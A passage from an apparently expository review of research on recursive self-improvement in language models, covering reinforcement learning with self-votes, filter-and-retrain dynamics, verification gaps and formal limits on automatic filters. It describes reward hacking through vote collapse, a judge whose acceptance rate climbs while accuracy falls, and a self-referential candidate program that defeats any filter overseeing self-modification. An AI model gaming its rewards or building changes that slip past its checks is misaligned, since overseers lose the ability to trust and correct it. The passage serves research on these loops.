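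Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in mathematics, code and image-based problems. The trained models solved more problems than their starting models when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

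More attempts also produce more lucky guesses, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. Both models had solved 25 such problems. The starting model had at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of them and the trained model to 23, so luck does not explain the result on these problems.

Yue and colleagues conclude that training made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce. Given enough attempts, the starting model could also solve almost every 2024 AIME problem that its trained version solved, and it gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its starting model at every number of attempts, as one would expect if it had learned new methods from DeepSeek-R1.

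Others replied that the training had been too short or too small. *ProRL*, a 2025 Nvidia paper that introduced a method for prolonged reinforcement learning, argued that long enough training does expand what a model can solve. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a one-trillion-parameter model. The model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept climbing. The paper describes this as a discovery phase followed by a sharpening phase.

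Too much training can also hide new abilities. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on the MATH training problems. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two other benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They explain the fall by where the training effort goes. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is

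1 − (7/8)^256,

which is 1 to 14 decimal places. More practice on that problem cannot improve pass@256, but it can still narrow the range of solutions the model tries. By the end of training, 64% of the problems were ones that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's level on difficult benchmarks.

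Ordinary training also enabled the model to solve some problems that its starting version had failed 256 times, although it stopped solving a larger number of others. The 256 failures do not prove that a problem was impossible for the starting version, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. Raising that success rate to one in ten would look like a new ability in one experiment and like greater reliability in another with more attempts.

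The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started directly from a pre-training checkpoint. When the model had first been fine-tuned on correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly made it more reliable. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuned model had already seen how to solve those questions, so it had less left to discover.

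Some of the most recent evidence still supports the narrower view. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) concludes that this kind of training changes which outputs a model produces but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally, though the finding concerns only arithmetic. Together, the experiments show that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve, especially early in training, but that the common methods mainly improve reliability and can stop the model from producing rare solutions.

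Losing rare solutions matters more in a repeated loop than in a single round, because the next round can only learn from problems that some attempt solves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes protecting problems that the starting model solves only occasionally. According to the paper, this preserves existing abilities, but new ones have to come from other methods, such as distillation, search or tools.

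### Rewarding the model's own vote

Reinforcement learning can run without an answer key if the model samples several answers to each question and is rewarded for the most common one. This often works at first. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an experiment in which it raised the majority-vote score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. That model appears to have memorised many of the benchmark's problems, but the method has also worked elsewhere, and the paper offers an explanation of why it works.

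Each update combines the signals from many questions, and a single question accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong vote therefore does little harm unless many wrong votes push the weights in the same direction. If B signals each have length 1 and their average alignment is ρ (0 for unrelated directions, 1 for identical ones), the length of their sum is

√(B × (1 + (B − 1)ρ)).

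For Qwen3-4B-Base, the researchers measured an alignment of about 0.022 among the signals from true answers on questions where the vote was right. The errors from wrong votes had an alignment of about 0.0002. By the formula, 256 of the signals add up to a length of about 41. The same number of errors add up to only 16 because most of them cancel out, and the gap widens with larger batches.

Wilson and colleagues confirmed that shared errors matter by corrupting the true rewards. Reversing 30% of the rewards at random did not change the direction of the update, but reversing the same share by a single rule based on response length changed it. In five models, the vote and the true answers gave updates that pointed the same way on average, but the model trained with true rewards still finished ahead over a full training run.

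Longer training can create errors that voting doesn't cancel. Voting rewards a model when its samples agree, and the model can reach perfect agreement by giving the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions. Asked how much sugar to dissolve in water, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. All its samples agreed, so both answers earned the full reward.

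*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports the same kind of failure. After a period of improvement, the model's reward jumped while its accuracy on held-out tests collapsed. *From the Inside Out* (2026) describes an earlier warning sign. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on its own votes, agreement among its answers rose much faster than when it trained on true rewards, but accuracy did not rise with it.

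Several methods try to delay or prevent this collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a method that compares a model's answers across rephrased versions of the same question. Its voting accuracy stayed stable in tests where ordinary voting declined sharply. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) mentions another method, TTRL-Guard, which intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the samples. These methods make the vote harder to exploit, but the vote is still based only on the model's own answers.

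### Multi-Agent Self-Supervision

A more successful loop uses the model's own judgment to select training data instead of rewarding agreement. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, applied it to open-ended research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy, which have no answer key. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, did all the work in each cycle:

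1. It wrote a plan for dividing a task among several copies of itself, carried out the plan and compared the result with the best so far. It then used its own feedback to write a better plan.
2. It carried out the best plan 18 times and ranked the results by comparing them in pairs.
3. The researchers fine-tuned it on the top-ranked attempts, without the plan in the prompt, so that it would learn to organise the work unaided.

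The training data for the first cycle was 119 attempts at eight tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the final results but were not used in the loop.

| Measure | Start | One cycle | Two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the starting model on three new tasks | not applicable | 53.9% | 69.9% |
| Agreement between the model's judgments and the outside judges' | 73% | 91% | 93% |
| ScienceAgentBench (scientific programming) | 28.8 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
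| DSBench (data science) | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 35.2 |

The model got better at both doing the research tasks and judging them, although its training data contained only attempts at the tasks. It also seems to have become a better planner. The starting model got better results with the first-cycle model's plans than with its own in 64% of comparisons. This is evidence of recursive self-improvement on a small scale, because the trained model supplies better plans and judgments for the next cycle. However, the training data included attempts at eight of the 12 tasks used to compare the plans.

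The wider gains were uneven. The score on MLR-Bench, which covers machine-learning research, rose from 1.58 to 2.40, but the changes on DSBench and Terminal-Bench were within the variation between repeated trials. The win rates come from only three new tasks, judged by two outside models. Lee and colleagues ran only two cycles, which may be too few to show a collapse, since the vote-based loops also improved for a while before they collapsed.

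## Statistical theory of filtering and retraining

Models trained through repeated rounds of generation, filtering and retraining often improve quickly and then level off, and some later get worse. Simple arithmetic reproduces all three patterns, and researchers have proved more general results about when each one occurs.

### Repeating the same filter

Take a single task, and assume that each round trains the generator to match its accepted outputs exactly. If the filter keeps correct answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a/b. A generator that started with success rate p therefore has odds, after t rounds, of

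p / (1 − p) × (a/b)^t.

With a = 0.95 and b = 0.05, the odds of a correct output grow 19-fold per round. A generator that starts at 1% correct reaches 16% after one round, 78% after two and 99% after three. Most of the data kept in the first round is wrong, but the share of errors falls as the filter is applied to each new model's outputs. Even the weak MATH-500 judges that Iyengar measured, whose a/b ratio was about 1.8, would take the generator from 1% to 99% in 16 rounds.

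This is far too optimistic, because it assumes that the filter is equally likely to accept every wrong answer and that this never changes.

### Giving each answer its own acceptance rate

Now let answer i have starting probability p_i and acceptance rate a_i. After t rounds its probability is

p_i × a_i^t / (the sum of p_j × a_j^t over all answers j).

Over enough rounds, differences in acceptance rate compound and outweigh any difference in initial probability. The loop ends up favouring the answer that the filter accepts most often, whether or not it is right.

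Suppose the right answer initially makes up 30% of a model's samples, and a language-model judge accepts it 60% of the time. One wrong answer makes up only 5%, but it is so persuasive that the judge accepts it 90% of the time. Other wrong answers make up the remaining 65%, and the judge accepts them 10% of the time.

| Round | Right answer | Persuasive wrong answer | Other wrong answers | Outputs the judge accepts |
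|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 5% | 65% | 29% |
| 1 | 62% | 16% | 22% | 53% |
| 2 | 70% | 26% | 4% | 66% |
| 3 | 64% | 36% | under 1% | 70% |
| 4 | 54% | 46% | under 1% | 74% |
| 5 | 44% | 56% | under 1% | 77% |
| 10 | 9% | 91% | under 1% | 87% |

Accuracy more than doubles in two rounds because the judge is good at removing the common mistakes. It then falls, and by the fifth round the persuasive wrong answer becomes more common than the right one. The judge's acceptance rate rises throughout, so developers who looked only at that rate would see steady progress. Rajput and colleagues point out that the training signal in such a loop depends on whether the judge accepts an answer, and never directly on whether the answer is correct.

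In this example, the judge's false acceptance rate rises even though the judge stays the same. It accepts 16% of the wrong answers at the start, 43% after one round and 79% after two, because the wrong answers that remain are the ones it tends to accept. Accuracy starts to fall once this rate exceeds 60%, the rate at which the judge accepts right answers.

A fixed test suite, by contrast, gives a program the same result every time. A correct program and a wrong one that passes all the tests both have an acceptance rate of 1, so their relative frequency never changes. The loop removes every program that fails a test and then stops improving.

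### Random and consistent errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed the same question for reinforcement learning with GRPO. Their basic model gives every wrong answer the same chance of a reward, as the first toy model does. The result depends on the sign of

J = a − b.

If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is negative, they take over, and if it is zero, nothing changes on average. As long as J is positive, a noisier check slows learning but does not change the final result. In an experiment that trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificial errors in the rewards, performance switched from rising to falling around J = 0, as predicted.

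Real tests make the same mistakes repeatedly, so artificial random errors may be a poor guide to them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a preregistered test of the prediction with naturally weak test suites. It reports that wrong programs that passed the tests did not multiply, which agrees with Rad and colleagues. But the share of such programs fell in only one of the three cases and stayed flat in the other two, even when one experiment ran for twice as long. The toy model predicts a flat share for a fixed test suite, although the experiments may have been too short to detect a slow decline.

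### New answers, variety and new tasks

In the toy model, an answer with zero probability stays at zero whatever its acceptance rate. Rad and colleagues find the same result in their model of GRPO. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so the practical limit is the number of samples.

Variety shrinks whenever acceptance rates differ, because each round of filtering and retraining compounds the differences. If a perfect filter accepts several correct answers equally, exact retraining preserves their relative frequencies, but GRPO does not. Rad and colleagues prove that, in their model, the correct answer that was most common at the start eventually displaces the other correct answers. This may explain why pass@k at large k can fall even when every reward is correct.

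The toy model also treats each task separately, so it cannot explain progress on a new one. In a real network, learning to solve one equation changes the weights used for others, which can raise the chance of a correct answer to another equation from one in a million to one in a hundred. Correct answers are then frequent enough for the filter to find some. How far a loop can go beyond its starting abilities therefore depends on generalization, which most of the published theory also leaves out.

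### People as the filter

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues proved a version of the toy model's main result for a filter made up of people. Users of the image generator Midjourney see four images for each request and choose one to enlarge, and some of the chosen images end up in training data. In Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, the user sees K outputs and chooses output x with probability proportional to e^(r(x)), where r(x) measures how much people like it. If K is very large, retraining on the choices multiplies the probability of x by

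e^(r(x)) / (the average of e^(r) over the model's outputs).

So e^(r(x)) acts as the acceptance rate. The effect is weaker with smaller K, and with K = 4 no image can become more than four times as likely in one round. Either way, the average of e^(r) rises until the model produces only the most preferred outputs among those it could produce at the start. Adding real data in every round prevents this complete loss of variety and still leaves the average higher than in the original data.

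People's tastes may also change as they see more model output. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, assume that users' preferences drift towards the model's current output. If training uses only the users' choices, an output with a large enough early lead takes over completely and users come to prefer it, so their final preferences depend on which output led early. With enough outside data in each round, the system settles into the same state wherever it starts.

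### The generation-verification gap

These models take the acceptance rates as given. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how useful models are as judges of their own work. They define the generation-verification gap as

(success rate among the outputs after filtering) − (success rate among all outputs).

A filter that raises a batch from 20% correct to 83% correct has a gap of 63 percentage points. The relative gap is this gap divided by the room for improvement, here 80 points, which is about 79%. Song and colleagues calculate the relative gap for each problem and average the results.

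For a round of self-improvement to work, they require three things. The generator's outputs must vary in quality, the judge must give a positive gap, and training must reproduce the filtered distribution closely. If training misses the filtered success rate by at most ε, then

improvement in one round ≥ gap − ε.

Measuring the gap directly avoids the common mistake of inferring it from the accuracy gained in fine-tuning, which can have other causes. When Song and colleagues fine-tuned the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 1.5, accuracy rose by more than the gap in the first round because the models also learned to put answers in the required format.

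The experiments used base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 responses to each problem and one judgment of each response. On mathematics, some small models, including Llama 2 7B, had no positive gap with almost every judging method, although they solved some of the problems. When models explained their reasoning before giving a score, the relative gap grew with pre-training compute. When different models wrote and judged the answers, the gap grew with a stronger judge and shrank with a stronger generator, whose mistakes were harder to spot.

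The gap also depends on the task. The table gives results for three Qwen 2 models on trivia questions and 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles.

| Model size | Trivia success rate | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku success rate | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

A model that does not know a fact has little to check its answer against, so it gains little from judging its own trivia answers. Sudoku is easier to check than to solve, yet only the largest model benefited from judging its own solutions, so a task that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard for a particular model to check.

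On grade-school mathematics, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate in models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) treats the gap as what drives improvement, which explains why progress slows as the gap closes. Under this theory, the gap can also stop shrinking before it reaches zero, so a loop may stall even though the language model still judges better than it solves.

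Combining different ways of judging answers can widen the gap. With Qwen 2 72B, three methods used separately gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points.

### Sharpening

The simplest form of self-judging scores a response by the probability the model gives it. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to study sharpening. It defines a model as sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, the model gives at least 1 − δ of its probability to the starting model's most likely response.

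The most likely response can be hard to find, because a model chooses one token at a time. Suppose it starts with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. A has three equally likely continuations, and B has only one. Choosing the likelier word at each step produces a response starting with A, which has a probability of 20%, but the response starting with B has a probability of 40%. In the worst case, finding the most likely response is computationally intractable, although calculating the probability of any given response is easy. Training can therefore make an answer easier to find without adding information to the model.

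One method draws N responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest probability and fine-tunes the model on these. Its cost depends on the coverage coefficient,

C = the average over prompts of 1 / (starting probability of the most likely response).

Let C be the average number of samples a model needs to draw before the best response to a prompt first appears, averaged over prompts, and let ε be the allowed error rate. Huang and colleagues prove that any method that only samples responses and looks up their probabilities needs, in the worst case, roughly in proportion to C/ε² samples. Fine-tuning on the best of N samples nearly achieves this limit. Reinforcement learning that seeks out unusual responses can need far fewer samples, but only if what it learns from one response helps it predict the value of others.

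These results concern how efficiently a model can concentrate on its most likely response, which may be wrong. Reinforcement learning with this score raises each response's probability to a power greater than one, then rescales the results so they sum to one. If three responses start at 40%, 30% and 30%, raising them to the tenth power and rescaling gives the first about 90%.

In practice, responses with higher probability were often more likely to be correct. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5-Mini on the most likely of 50 responses to each problem. Compared with the starting model choosing the most likely token at each step, this raised accuracy by 19% on MATH but only 2% on GSM8K, in relative terms. These gains look somewhat larger because they reported the best version saved during each training run. Selecting by probability without training sometimes made answers worse. GPT-3.5's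 accuracy fell on GSM8K because short responses, which tend to have higher probabilities, left out useful reasoning.

### Convergence with a little outside help

A loop can escape the limits of its starting model if some answers come from elsewhere. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, prove that very few of these outside answers need to be correct. Their method resembles boosting, a classic technique that builds an accurate classifier from many weak ones by concentrating on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Each round has three steps:

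1. The model makes k attempts at every task, and a perfect check keeps a correct answer if there is one.
2. The tasks with no correct answer go to an outside source, such as human annotators. At least a fraction β of its answers are correct, but nobody knows which ones.
3. The model trains on all the data so far, with a total weight of α on each round's outside answers.

The proof assumes that training matches the mixture of answers to each task exactly. It guarantees a success rate of at least 1 − ε, with high probability, after

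log(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

rounds, provided that k is large enough. For example, let only one outside answer in ten be correct (β = 0.1), and set both α and the target error ε to 0.01. The formula gives 74 rounds, and with 1,000 tasks the model needs about 156 attempts per task in each round.

This works because the outside source only has to supply a correct answer to each task once. The model then sometimes produces that answer, which passes the check, and repeated selection gives it more weight than the wrong answers. In each round the outside source correctly answers at least a tenth of the remaining tasks, so the number of unsolved tasks shrinks exponentially.

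The theorem makes the demanding assumption that β never falls, even when only the hardest tasks remain. Annotators who solved the easiest tenth of a set of coding problems would probably solve a smaller share of the rest. Amin and colleagues reply that annotators can also correct the improving model's nearly right answers, which is easier than writing answers from scratch. That is plausible for tasks humans can do, but it doesn't help with problems that nobody can solve. The theorem also covers only the training tasks.

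The method was tested over five rounds with Gemma 2 2B. A second copy of the original model simulated the outside source and had a fixed number of attempts to divide among the tasks it received.

| Training method | GSM8K test score | MBPP test score (Python) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| Unfiltered outputs | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Correct outputs only | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| Correct outputs, plus outside answers to random tasks | 42.0% | 33.4% |
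| Correct outputs, plus outside answers to failed tasks | 44.6% | 32.8% |

On GSM8K, the outside answers raised the score by 7.5 points over filtering alone, even though some of them were wrong. Most of that gain remained when the outside source worked on random tasks, so concentrating on failures accounted for less of it. On MBPP, the three filtered versions scored about the same. The versions with outside answers also used more compute, because the second model made thousands of extra attempts in every round.

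### Retraining with a biased filter

Amin and colleagues assume a perfect check. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies an imperfect check in linear regression, where a model estimates a set of numbers θ* from noisy data. The filter has its own estimate, θ_c, and accepts only synthetic data points close enough to what θ_c predicts. The distance between θ_c and θ* is the filter's bias.

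In a single round, filtering removes some of the random error in the model's estimate but pulls it towards θ_c. The model improves if the first effect is larger, which is most likely when the original data are scarce and the filter is fairly accurate. Over k rounds, the model's estimate θ_k satisfies

average of |θ_k − θ_c|² ≤ ρ^(2k) × average of |θ_0 − θ_c|² + sampling error,

where ρ is less than 1. If the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the sampling error disappears and the model converges to θ_c, not to the truth. A stricter filter gets there sooner but does not change the destination.

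Early gains can reverse when the filter is biased. Suppose the true value is 10, the filter's estimate is 11, the model's first estimate is 9.5, and each round halves the model's distance to the filter's estimate. The model's estimate moves to 10.25, 10.63 and 10.81, so its error falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in the first round and then rises to 0.63 and 0.81. A model that started at 15 would improve in every round, but its error would never fall below 1. The filter thus keeps the error from growing without limit, but the model ends up better than it began only if its initial error is larger than the filter's bias.

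Yi and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a small image generator trained on 500 handwritten digits. In each round, a second network, trained to recognise real digits, kept the most realistic 10% of the generator's images. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality (lower is better), close to the 17.6 of one trained on all 60,000 real images. The best filter had been trained on those 60,000 images, so its selections passed information from them to the generator. With filters trained on fewer images, the generator levelled off early or got worse.

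### Can a closed loop learn about the world?

A more general argument uses information theory. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures, in bits, how much Z reveals about X. Let X be the facts a model should learn and Z_t the model after t rounds. If the model writes its own training data and nothing else enters the loop, everything in Z_{t+1} comes from Z_t and random chance. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, then gives

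I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t).

For example, let X be the result of a fair coin toss, which the model reports correctly 90% of the time. Its report contains about 0.53 bits of information about X. If the next model copies the report with a 5% error rate, its own report is right 86% of the time and contains about 0.42 bits. A perfect copy would preserve the 0.53 bits, but no amount of retraining on the reports could increase them.

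*On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) applies this argument to recursive self-improvement. The first version claimed to prove that models must degenerate as the share of real data in their training approaches zero. The revised version makes narrower claims. A model trained to imitate its own outputs perfectly stays the same, so imitation provides no direction of improvement. If each round uses N samples, random sampling also removes an average of 1/N of the model's remaining variety per round, measured by the chance that two of its outputs differ. At N = 100, about 37% of the original variety remains after 100 rounds.

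In Zenil's simplest model, the share of real data can approach zero without causing collapse, because convergence depends on the real data's total influence over all rounds rather than its share in the latest one. If the real shares in successive rounds are one half, one third, one quarter and so on, the trained model still converges to the real distribution. If they are one quarter, one ninth, one sixteenth and so on, half of the initial error is never removed.

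Zenil also gives the main reply to the argument, which is that successful loops are not closed. The rules of chess decide who won, a proof checker rejects invalid proofs, and tests and physical measurements give results that the model does not control. All of these can guide training even if a model wrote every example. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, express this by adding an outside signal S to the inequality:

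I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t).

The last term is the information that S gives about X beyond what the model already contains. In the coin example, someone who looks at the coin can supply the missing 0.47 bits. A positive term makes improvement possible but does not guarantee it, since training may fail to use the signal. The signal can also arrive slowly, because a perfect pass-or-fail verdict provides one bit if the model succeeds half the time but only about 0.08 bits if it succeeds 1% of the time.

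The inequality also doesn't account for the computation needed to use information. As Zenil notes, a large number already determines its prime factors, but finding them can take enormous computation. Axioms likewise determine which theorems follow from them, yet a new proof is still valuable. Sharpening is possible because a model may similarly contain an answer that it rarely produces. Information theory therefore limits what a model in a closed loop can learn about outside facts, such as the result of an experiment, much more tightly than what it can work out from information it already has.

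An outside signal can keep helping only if it does not simply follow the model. Li and colleagues describe a judge that inferred its own grading criteria and was trained repeatedly on its earlier judgments. It accepted fewer answers in each round and eventually rejected almost everything, although the answers never changed. Freezing the judge prevents this drift, but a frozen copy of the starting model contains no more information about the world than that model.

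A fixed filter is enough for a fixed task such as chess. Zenil argues that broad self-improvement is harder because the system may also have to improve its tests and choose new goals. It would then need to tell whether a new test is better than the old one, and no procedure can decide in every case whether a change to a program improves it.

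## Formal models of recursive improvement

One round of a generate-and-filter loop takes one version of a system and returns another, and the next round starts from the result. If S_t is the system after t rounds and F is the round, then

S_{t+1} = F(S_t).

As with any repeated function, the system may reach a version that F no longer changes, drift away from its goal, or change faster with each step. In recursive self-improvement, S includes the improver (the procedure that proposes the next version), so F can improve too.

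In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, which could start an "intelligence explosion". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good's argument describes a feedback loop in technological development, which may include many AI systems, human researchers and their equipment.

### Accepting a new version of the system

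Accepting a new version of a system is riskier than accepting a training example. A wrong program in a training set is one example among thousands, but a bad new version produces all the later candidates. A new version is also harder to check. A proof checker can determine in a finite number of steps whether a proof is valid, whereas the value of a new version depends on everything it will do, including the changes it will make to itself. A candidate version can even contain a copy of the filter and behave differently depending on the filter's decision.

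*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) studies a simple case with a finite list of programs and a perfect filter. Each program proposes replacements at random, with its own fixed probabilities, and the system switches whenever a proposed program has a lower score. The score is the expected number of steps needed to reach the best program, so it measures how good a program is as an improver.

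In Wang's example with four programs, program 3 proposes each of the four equally often, while program 2 proposes the best program three times out of four. If the system kept using program 3 until it found the best one, it would need four steps on average. Switching to program 2 whenever it comes up cuts the average to 2.7. In simulations with up to about a million programs, the number of steps grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs. But the loop was fast because its filter used scores that Wang had calculated in advance, and calculating them took longer than checking every program to find the best.

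### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, replaced the score with a proof. A Gödel machine starts with one program that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs about the machine itself. The search uses axioms describing the hardware, the initial software, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The machine rewrites itself only after proving that

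utility of switching to the new program at time t > utility of keeping the current one.

The new program can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. The proof has to account for the time the switch takes, but it does not have to calculate the exact utility of switching or of not switching. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a frequently used subroutine is worth a brief interruption.

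If the machine keeps its current program, it continues to search for better rewrites. A proof that switching now is better therefore also shows that waiting for a better rewrite is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber calls the change globally optimal in this sense. The proof also covers the effects on all later self-modifications, so the machine does not need separate proofs for improving itself, improving its improver and so on.

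This guarantee depends on the axioms. If they describe the environment wrongly, the machine can prove that a harmful change is useful, just as Lean can accept a correct proof of a mistranslated theorem. The machine must also ignore any useful change that it cannot prove useful from its axioms in the time available.

The initial search is extremely slow. It tries every possible proof-writing program, giving more time to those with a higher prior probability P. If a program with probability P finds a proof in f steps, the search needs at most a constant multiple of f/P steps. For a program made of 100 binary instructions, P can be 2^(−100), which makes 1/P about 10^30. The machine could later speed up its search, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile.

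*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) proposed avoiding these costs by judging changes by their observed effect on performance. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang report in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026) that practical systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, have also replaced proof with empirical tests.

### A candidate that defeats any filter

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether any automatic filter could accept every true improvement and nothing else. They treat each version of an agent as a program. The filter is also a program. It takes the current version p and a candidate q, and always halts with a decision to accept or reject q.

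Their simplest example gives a program a true score of 1 if it halts and outputs 1 when run on the input 0, and a score of 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. The candidate q works as follows:

```
program q:
    run the filter on the pair (p, q)
    if the filter accepts q, output 0
    if the filter rejects q, output 1
```

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. Since the filter always halts, q halts too, and the filter's decision about q is wrong either way.

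| Filter's decision on q | Output of q | True score of q | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | Accepts a change that is no improvement |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | Rejects a true improvement |

The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, provided that some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no program can decide every case of a nontrivial question about what other programs compute. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that exploits the filter. They also extend the proof to an easier task.

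In the easier task, the filter receives a list of candidates and has to find only one improvement, if the list contains any. It may also read the code of the generator that writes the list. The generator can still make it fail by listing a program that outputs 0 if the filter selects it and 1 otherwise, followed by endless copies of p. If the filter selects the first program, it has not selected an improvement. Otherwise, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

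Making the filter random does not help. If its decisions were wrong at most a third of the time for every pair of programs, another program could try all the filter's possible coin tosses and make the more likely decision. That program would be an always-correct filter, which cannot exist. Keeping the filter secret makes the bad candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists, and a generator may learn to predict the filter from its past decisions. The theorem does not cover a filter that consults a person, though the person could still be wrong.

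### Guarantees within fixed limits

Reliable filtering becomes possible again if it only has to cover what happens within fixed limits. Moser and colleagues cap the number of candidates, the number of steps for generating each one, and the number of steps for running it. The filter can then run the candidates in turn and return the first whose measured score beats the current version's. It always halts, selects only candidates that raise the measured score, and finds an improvement if the generator produces one within the limits.

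The earlier trick no longer works. Suppose the filter may run each of 100 candidates for up to 1,000 steps. A candidate that tries to run the whole filter inside itself will use up its 1,000 steps before that inner run reaches a decision, and will score 0. The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the filter can calculate them in advance. Moser and colleagues have also proved this result and the two impossibility theorems in Lean.

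The guarantee covers only the measured score. A system can get worse in every round even when every decision about that score is correct. In an example with ten tasks, the true score is the number of tasks a program eventually solves, and the measured score is the number it solves before a timeout. The starting version solves all ten tasks, but too slowly to get credit for any. Each new version solves one more task quickly but fails another that the previous version solved slowly.

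| Round | Solved before the timeout | Solved after the timeout | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The filter correctly accepts every version, because the measured score rises each time. None of the candidates is deceptive. By the fifth round, the measured score is perfectly accurate, but the system has lost half its ability.

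A longer timeout would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation with a larger budget from time to time. Developers would also need to save old versions to undo the damage. The example proves that this kind of drift is possible, but not that it is common. It is an open question how fast the drift can grow when the generator adapts to the schedule of larger tests.

### Why proof-based filters miss improvements

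A filter that requires a proof can avoid every false acceptance if its proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many true improvements. Under Moser and colleagues' simple score, a candidate q that outputs 1 improves on p if p never outputs 1. This is the case, for example, if p runs forever, but no amount of running p can confirm that it will never stop.

A proof-based filter misses infinitely many true improvements. A computer can list every valid proof, and so every change the filter would ever accept. If the filter missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to that list would give a list of every true improvement. No computer can produce such a list, because a computer that could would also be able to list every program that never outputs 1. By running all programs and noting which ones do output 1, it could then decide whether any given program ever outputs 1, which is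 known to be impossible.

These worst-case results rule out any single automatic method that works perfectly for all programs and generators. They do not show that self-improvement is impossible, or that a filter will often fail on the changes developers actually consider. Schmidhuber similarly argued that the infinite range of cases covered by Rice's theorem matters little to a machine that will encounter a limited number of events in its lifetime.

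### Finding solutions faster or accepting new ones

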